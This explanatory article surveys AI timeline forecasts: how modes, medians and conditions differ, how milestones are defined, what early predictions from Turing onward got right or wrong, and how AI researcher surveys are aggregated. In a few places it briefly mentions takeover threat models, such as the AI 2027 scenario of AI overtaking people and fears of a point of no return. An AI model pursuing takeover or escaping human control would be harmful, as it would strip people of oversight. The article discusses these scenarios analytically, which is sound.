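# Forecasts of When Human-Level and Superhuman AI Will Arrive, and Criticism of What Such Forecasts Do Socially

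## What a timeline forecast says

A timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a defined level of ability, such as doing most intellectual work about as well as people. Researchers have made such forecasts since 1950. In recent years company heads, professional forecasters and government advisers have made them too, and the dates now figure in investment decisions and arguments over new laws.

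Published forecasts differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050. The AI researchers whom Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave 2047 or 2116, depending on the question's wording. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because the numbers stand for different things.

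### Mode, median and mean

Nobody knows when human-level or superhuman AI will arrive, so a careful forecaster gives each year a probability. The invented forecast below covers only six possible years to keep the arithmetic short.

| Year | Chance that the event happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 15% | 60% |
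| 2033 | 15% | 75% |
| 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| 2058 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median is 2030, the year when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is 2034, because the average number of years after 2028 is 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.10 × 30 = 6. All three dates correctly summarise the same belief, but someone who hears only "2028" will probably not guess that this forecaster sees a 70% chance of a later year.

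The mean is very sensitive to the latest dates in a forecast. Moving the last 10% of the probability from 2058 to 2098 raises the mean to 2038 but doesn't change the mode or the median. If that 10% stood for "never", the mean would be undefined, while the median would still be 2030. This is a good reason to quote medians, as most forecasters do.

Real forecasts also tend to be skewed toward later dates, because an event that has not happened yet can come only so soon but can be delayed almost indefinitely. In April 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong tournament record, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) report in *Timelines Forecast* that his median was 2030 and that his 80% range ran from 2026, four years before the median, to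 beyond 2050, more than twenty years after it.

The best-known case of confusion between these numbers is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that *Timelines Forecast* accompanied. *AI 2027* narrated in detail how AI might overtake people during 2027. That was the team's modal year, and their medians were later. For AGI, Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for general readers, explained at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would be annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, one faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible.

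The way they wrote the story may also have biased it toward early dates. They drafted one period, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until the end. Any particular delay, such as a failed training run or a chip shortage, is unlikely in a given month, so people writing this way tend to leave it out, even when some delay is quite likely overall.

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast dates. His group, the AI Futures Project, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the old mode, the 2027 of the title, with a new median or with the output of a new model. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Both forecasts had therefore lengthened, though Kokotajlo's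 by less than a comparison with 2027 would suggest. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

### Which event the date refers to

A forecast must include an event as well as a date. This table lists the most common milestones, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the research work of an AI company | Well enough that the company would rather rely on the AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI |
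| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Most intellectual work | About as well as people; definitions vary |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, unaided | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, unaided | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Superintelligence | Nearly all intellectual tasks | Much better than the best humans |

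The order is only rough, because the milestones differ in breadth as well as difficulty. A superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people in the world, but only in one field. HLMI and full automation of labour, read literally, include manual work and require machines to do it more cheaply than people. An AI could reason better than every living scientist and still fall short of both milestones if no robot could wire a new house for less than an electrician charges. The two milestones are defined in nearly the same way, since occupations consist largely of tasks, yet respondents put them about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap.

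Some forecasters define more steps along the way. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this demanding definition when they give a date for AGI. They define superintelligence as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

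AGI is the loosest of the terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a much stricter definition. In each mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

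In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and both the company's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chip maker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The model had just set a record on a reasoning benchmark run by the foundation ARC Prize, which called the result significant progress but said it was not claiming AGI. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) sensibly attributes such disagreements to different meanings of the term. Some people mean AI that does well-specified tasks under supervision, while others mean AI that an employer could trust to work unsupervised. The meaning of "superintelligence" is becoming less clear too. That same month President Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence",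 while keeping the old legal definition for the time being.

The same abbreviation can mean different things in different forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a study based on a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, HLMI mostly stands for "human-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is much easier to meet than a definition that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

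Two people can agree completely about the technology and still name dates decades apart if they are asked about different milestones. Suppose both expect software to do nearly all desk work to a professional standard by 2029, and cheap robots that can replace electricians and nurses in 2055. The one asked about AGI, in the sense of OpenAI's charter, would say 2029, while the one asked about HLMI would say 2055.

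Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains lagged adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI could be much shorter, though there may still be one.

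People who worry about catastrophe use the word "timelines" for yet other events. In a November 2026 post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several, including the time until AI has taken over AI research, the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until everyone is dead. Even one person's forecasts can refer to different events. In the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians, the November 2020 entry is a date for the "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry is a date for automating 99% of fully remote jobs.

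Better definitions would not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues note that even when the definition is fixed, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### What has to hold for the forecast to apply

Most timelines are conditional forecasts, which hold only if stated conditions are met. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe such as nuclear war or a pandemic, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. When asking about HLMI, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". They gave no such instruction for full automation of labour, which is one possible reason respondents forecast a later date for it.

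Forecasters have not always made clear whether their dates allow for non-technical slowdowns. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supplementary material had implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, when in practice some of them had assumed there would be none. They decided that from then on their dates would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That November, three of the group's members and their colleagues published a 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher, also assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

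The condition attached to a forecast can matter as much as the trend behind it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2028 if nobody slows down and 10% if governments step in, and thinks intervention has a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 45%. The median date assuming no slowdown is therefore 2028 or earlier, while the overall median is later, even though both reflect the same beliefs about the technology. If governments do step in and the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the conditional forecast remains untested, which makes this kind of forecast harder to score.

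Some forecasts have conditions that are easy to miss. The 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the unconditional chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The panel's conditional figure of 75% by 2065 becomes 60%, so the unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065.

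Sarma and colleagues would like more forecasting questions that are conditional on choices somebody can make. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance is little help to an official who wants to know whether a given policy would change that chance.

### Accuracy, origin and effect

A forecast raises three questions that call for different evidence: whether it is accurate, why its author holds it, and how it affects the people who hear it. Readers can judge accuracy by comparing the forecast with events or, before the event, by checking its data and reasoning. The author's belief may depend on that reasoning, and also on their job, friends or hopes. Evidence of the forecast's effect comes from what listeners then believe, fund, vote for or abandon.

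In December 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years off; by October 2026 his date was 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide reports that he has also acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. A listener may fairly wonder whether language chosen for effect matches the speaker's private estimate. That question is easily confused with whether human-level AI will arrive by 2029, which depends on how the technology develops.

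Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their scenario was not an exhortation and that their goal was predictive accuracy. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer toward a good future. These aims are compatible, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

Forecasts of near dates can have a strong effect on an audience. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how people who fear an AI takeover began giving far more urgent warnings within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. The main trigger was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that the AI company Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as before. Most people in that community still thought the extreme dangers were more likely a few years away than a few months, and Anthropic had redacted the most important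 evidence. Judging whether the dates are right requires going back to the measurements.

Critics of timelines are mostly concerned with their effect on people. Some say that near dates rouse people to fund, regulate or build, whether or not the evidence supports the dates. Others say that near dates persuade people that it is too late to do anything.

Either reaction could change the date. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, for instance by drawing in money that speeds up the work. It is self-defeating if publication makes the event less likely, for instance by alarming governments into a pause. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and, in the same post, call for an industry-wide halt to prevent it.

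## Predictions from Turing to the early 2000s

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first well-known dated prediction of an intelligent machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play this "imitation game" so well that, after five minutes of questions, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them.

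Turing reasoned mostly from the size of the program. He guessed that the game would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, somewhat less than the lowest estimates of the brain's capacity. Engineers could already build machines with 10⁷, and electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he thought the main obstacle was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, provided they discarded nothing. He hoped for a quicker method and suggested programming a simple "child" machine and then teaching it, which is much closer to how companies build AI today than writing the whole program by hand.

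Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view. He published it anyway because he thought conjectures suggest useful lines of research and do no harm as long as readers can tell them from proven facts. Many later critics of timelines think such forecasts can do harm even then.

### Extending the first laboratory successes

By 1957 researchers could cite working programs. That November Herbert Simon gave a talk in Pittsburgh that he had written with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. In the talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements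 about programs. Without giving a date, they added that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes much of Simon and Newell's evidence, which was a short list of successes. Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had a program that found proofs in logic. Other computers played checkers fairly well, designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. These programs relied on rules of thumb instead of trying every possibility, and Simon and Newell took this as the beginning of a general theory of how people solve problems. They warned, however, that there were still very few examples.

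Burck (1964), in the Fortune magazine article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice, but that Simon stood by the forecast, which had three years left to run.

Simon made his broadest prediction in 1960, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually quote it from a 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon was arguing from comparative advantage, the principle that people keep the work in which machines have the smallest lead. People could therefore keep jobs even if machines could do everything,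 so the passage limits Simon's technical claim less than Muehlhauser suggests.

In 1961 Marvin Minsky of MIT, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he died in 2016. In 1964 he told Burck that a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, and might never come if they loafed. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

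Minsky may never have made the prediction he is most often quoted for. Darrach (1970), writing in Life magazine, quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying this in a letter at the time and later called the quotation made up. The article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Turing "Ronald", and it claims that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon alone for months if properly equipped. Minsky later said that he and the computer scientist John McCarthy had agreed that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981. Minsky wrote the 1967 statement himself, so it is a safer guide to what he thought.

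These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives the median answer as fifty years, or 2022. The survey is better evidence of expert opinion than a few famous quotations, though some of the respondents may have become more cautious after the disappointments of the late 1960s.

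### Dreyfus and Lighthill

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that early successes in AI were poor evidence that human-level machines would follow. Work on translation, games and problem-solving, he argued, had succeeded quickly on simple tasks and then progressed very slowly on harder ones. Researchers described each program as a first step toward human intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to the first man to climb a tree claiming progress toward reaching the moon. An early success is evidence of progress toward human intelligence only if the same approach can lead all the way there, and nobody had shown that it could.

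Some people in the field had similar doubts. Burck quotes John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who compared themselves to pioneers on the edge of a new continent. They said they had tested their axes on twigs, and that for all they knew the continent was two light-years across.

This is a strong objection to the dates, but it doesn't show that machines can never match people. Dreyfus also argued, more ambitiously, that people depend on context and know-how that nobody can fully write down as rules. Later researchers largely avoided that problem by building systems that learn from examples. His point about first steps still holds against Simon and Newell, because the programs they cited were very little evidence of how much work was left.

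In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's Science Research Council. He concluded that the results had fallen far short of what researchers had promised, and he blamed much of the shortfall on "combinatorial explosion". For example, a program that considers 30 possible moves at each turn must examine 900 sequences to look two turns ahead and 729 million to look six turns ahead. A method that works on a small problem can therefore be useless on a slightly larger one, even on a much faster computer, which helps explain why early successes were a poor guide to later progress.

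According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Lighthill's report led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. US defence funding for AI fell at about the same time, and the US government had already cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. It is less clear how much these cuts damaged the field as a whole. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the subject, thought the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up, and described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". Most of the excitement in those years was about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. Few experts still spoke of expecting human-level AI within a couple of decades.

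### Comparing computers with the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, thought the early programs had failed because computers were far too weak. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that this view was unpopular in the 1970s. McCarthy, his adviser, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec estimated in 1974 that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second, a million times as many as the computers AI researchers were using. By the time of his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had raised this estimate to 10¹³, and he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030.

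Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) raised the estimate again, to 10¹⁴. The calculation starts from the retina because engineers had written programs that do a similar job.

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. This is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
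3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
4. A typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS available. The remaining gap was a factor of 200,000, or between 17 and 18 doublings.
5. If computers doubled in power every 12 months, they would close the gap in about 2016. If they doubled every 18 months, they would close it in about 2024.

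Moravec concluded that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030. He found some support in chess. He estimated that IBM's Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's computing power when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because he had no independent way of measuring how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

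The scaling from retina to brain is just as uncertain. In the published discussion of Moravec's paper, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually specialised tissue. He made a separate estimate from the connections between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10¹⁶ operations per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower bound of his estimate. For the upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷.

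The following table shows when Moravec's 500-MIPS computer would catch up with the brain on each estimate. All three doubling times are Moravec's. He gives two years for the period after the war, 18 months for the 1980s, and 12 months for the late 1990s.

| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
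| 10¹⁶ (Sandberg) | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper bound) | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

The predicted dates also depend on the choice of computer. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and got dates of 2004 to 2008 for his lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for his upper bound. He thought leading AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer for comparable machines.

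All these dates are for hardware, and someone still has to write the software or work out how to make a machine learn it. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec had taken his examples of steady progress from areas such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers avoided because they seemed to depend on computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster computers might not help much. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computing power and knowledge, but that computing power was what limited progress at the time.

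In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines running 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after he expected such hardware to be affordable. Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012. His paper set out the case for superintelligence in the first third of the 21st century, but in a 2008 postscript he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. In 2020, the "biological anchors" model again used the brain as a yardstick, this time to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI.

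In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the hardware trend to predict superhuman intelligence within thirty years, through AI, computer networks or close links between people and computers. He expected it to start a runaway process much like I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. A critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that he could be wrong if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed. The hardware of the day might then be ten orders of magnitude too weak, progress in chips could level off in the early 2000s, and the runaway process might never happen.

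The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the most specific dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020 and machines to pass Turing's test by 2029, which left roughly another decade for software. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept the 2029 date and predicted that the "singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humans, would come in 2045. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, he reached such dates by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, back to vacuum tubes and mechanical calculators and then forward several more decades.

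### How the predictions look in 2026

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: a computer passes as human for five minutes | About 2000 | About 25 years late |
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important theorem | 1967 | In 1996 a program proved a conjecture that had been open for sixty years |
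| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are programs or statements about them | 1967 | Failed |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can | 1980 | Failed |
| Minsky: AI is "substantially solved" | 1990s | Failed |
| Moravec: home computers match the brain's power | Before 2030 | About right, if 10¹⁴ is the right figure |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes Turing's test | 2029 | Open or already met, depending on the test |

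Some of the predictions are too vague for the table. Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to admire the computer's music, and in the same talk Simon mentioned a competent judge who already found one machine's compositions aesthetically interesting. Their "visible future" had no end date. Turing's expectation about how people would talk is also hard to score, because many people now say that a chatbot is thinking but many others still contradict them.

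Turing's main prediction is much clearer. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators talked to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for five minutes and correctly identified the person only 27% of the time, well below Turing's limit of 70%. By that standard, the machine Kurzweil predicted arrived early. But in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029 under much stricter rules, with judges interviewing each contestant for two hours.

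Vinge's range still has four years left, and it looks far more plausible than it did when he proposed it. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Anthropic's models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May, according to the newsletter Telling the Future. AI is now clearly superhuman at some kinds of intellectual work, but not yet at every kind. Several current forecasters, including Hassabis and the AI Futures Project, predict human-level AI or superhuman AI researchers within Vinge's range and close to Kurzweil's date of 2029.

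The brain comparisons deserve some credit, since modern AI depends on enormous amounts of cheap computing. But they were much more accurate about hardware than about what would follow from it. A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate for the brain by 2005, within the range Bostrom had calculated, but in October of that year Bostrom noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Researchers needed many more years to find learning methods that could use that much computing power well.

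## How surveys of AI researchers produce a date

A survey combines many researchers' guesses into a single date, which depends heavily on whom the organisers ask and how they word the question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2016, reports the best-known early example, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied (31%). The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom called this "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term that AI Impacts later defined much more demandingly.

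The four groups surveyed replied at very different rates. Answers came from 72 of 111 people who had attended two conferences on AGI and its impacts, 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 26 of 250 members of a Greek AI association. People interested enough in AGI to attend a conference about it therefore supplied 42% of the answers. Their median date was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors.

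AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has tried to avoid this problem by writing to everyone it can find who has recently published at leading AI venues. It has run its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions.

### Who answers

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from five conferences and a journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to opt in.

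With a 15% response rate, the sample could still be quite biased. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (2025), Grace reports looking up details of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84% of it. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

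But nobody can look up what non-respondents think about timelines. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may attract researchers unusually optimistic about the field. Most of Grace's other checks test whether people worried about human extinction were more likely to reply, so they provide weaker evidence about the dates.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent sees one of two kinds of question, chosen at random. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, the team asks how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. In the "fixed-years" version, it asks for the chance that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For most other milestones the last figure is 50 years. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

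Either way, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, which the team then turns into a date.

1. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. The team picks the values that minimise the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ is the person's probability for year tᵢ and F(tᵢ) is the curve's.
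2. For each future year, it takes the mean of everybody's probabilities. This produces one average curve.
3. It reads off the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only three respondents, with medians of 5, 20 and 100 years from now. An exponential curve for each, which is a gamma curve with shape 1, keeps the arithmetic simple. The chance that the event has happened after t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the respondent's median.

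| Years from now | Median of 5 years | Median of 20 years | Median of 100 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16% | 3% | 23% |
| 18 | 92% | 46% | 12% | 50% |
| 42 | 99.7% | 77% | 25% | 67% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 82% |

The average curve reaches 50% after about 18 years. The mean of the three medians is much later, at about 42 years, because the one answer of 100 years raises it.

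That person has much less influence on the average curve. If their median were 1,000 years, the mean of the medians would jump to 342 years, but the average curve would still reach 50% after about 22. Someone who thinks the event will never happen can lower the average curve by at most a third. Some real respondents do write "never" or "infinity", which would make a plain mean of the years useless. The team records these answers as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to the results.

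The survey's headline date is roughly the date one would get by adopting a randomly chosen respondent's forecast without knowing in advance whose it would be, rather than the average of the dates respondents gave.

### The dates from each round

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
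| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The 2022 survey's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sometimes appears as 2060 because the team later improved its code and data cleaning.

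Researchers' expectations for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, and a separate 2019 survey fits this pattern. Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* that 524 researchers responded, about 17% of those invited. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 of human-level machine intelligence, which the study defined as a less demanding milestone than HLMI. Zhang's team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. This group's date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could easily have been chance.

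The date then moved more than a decade earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The team had also begun recruiting from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the new sample doesn't explain the change.

It is less clear what the respondents had learned. The 2022 and 2023 rounds also included the same 32 questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. The expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Some dates could not move much earlier, since respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years. Even so, the researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about the distant goal than about these specific tasks.

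### The effect of fixing the years or the probabilities

The two versions of the HLMI question ask about the same belief, so they should give about the same date. In 2023, the answers of people who were given probabilities and asked for years implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the answers of people who were given years and asked for probabilities implied a 50% chance within 34. The published figure of 24 years comes from giving the two versions equal weight.

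*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, shows the same effect in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. The median respondent said 20 years when asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, but 30% when asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years. The survey team had assigned the two wordings at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the wording.

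The effect also appears in questions about things other than HLMI. About 85% of people given fixed probabilities thought there would be an even chance of automating a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among people given fixed years, only about half gave 2043 a probability of 50% or more. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% presupposes that such a year exists, which may nudge doubters toward naming one. Asking for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest that the event could well be decades away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they use both. This is a reasonable compromise, but their date of 2047 would have been about 2040 or 2057 if they had used only one.

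### Why full automation comes so much later

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour is even larger. It was 56 years in the latest round and more than a century in 2022, although the two definitions are nearly the same. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of the two questions, so no respondent has contradicted themselves, but the two groups should have held similar opinions.

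The "no major disruption" condition applies only to HLMI. If it explained the whole gap, both dates could be sound, because the later one would account for the risk of war, economic collapse and so on.

Disruption seems unlikely to explain the gap between the two forecasts. In the 2023 round, the chance of HLMI reached 50% in 2047, but the chance of full automation was still only 20% in 2051. For disruption to account for that, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent full automation by the middle of the century, since 0.4 × 50% = 20%. Some respondents may be that pessimistic, but the average one probably isn't.

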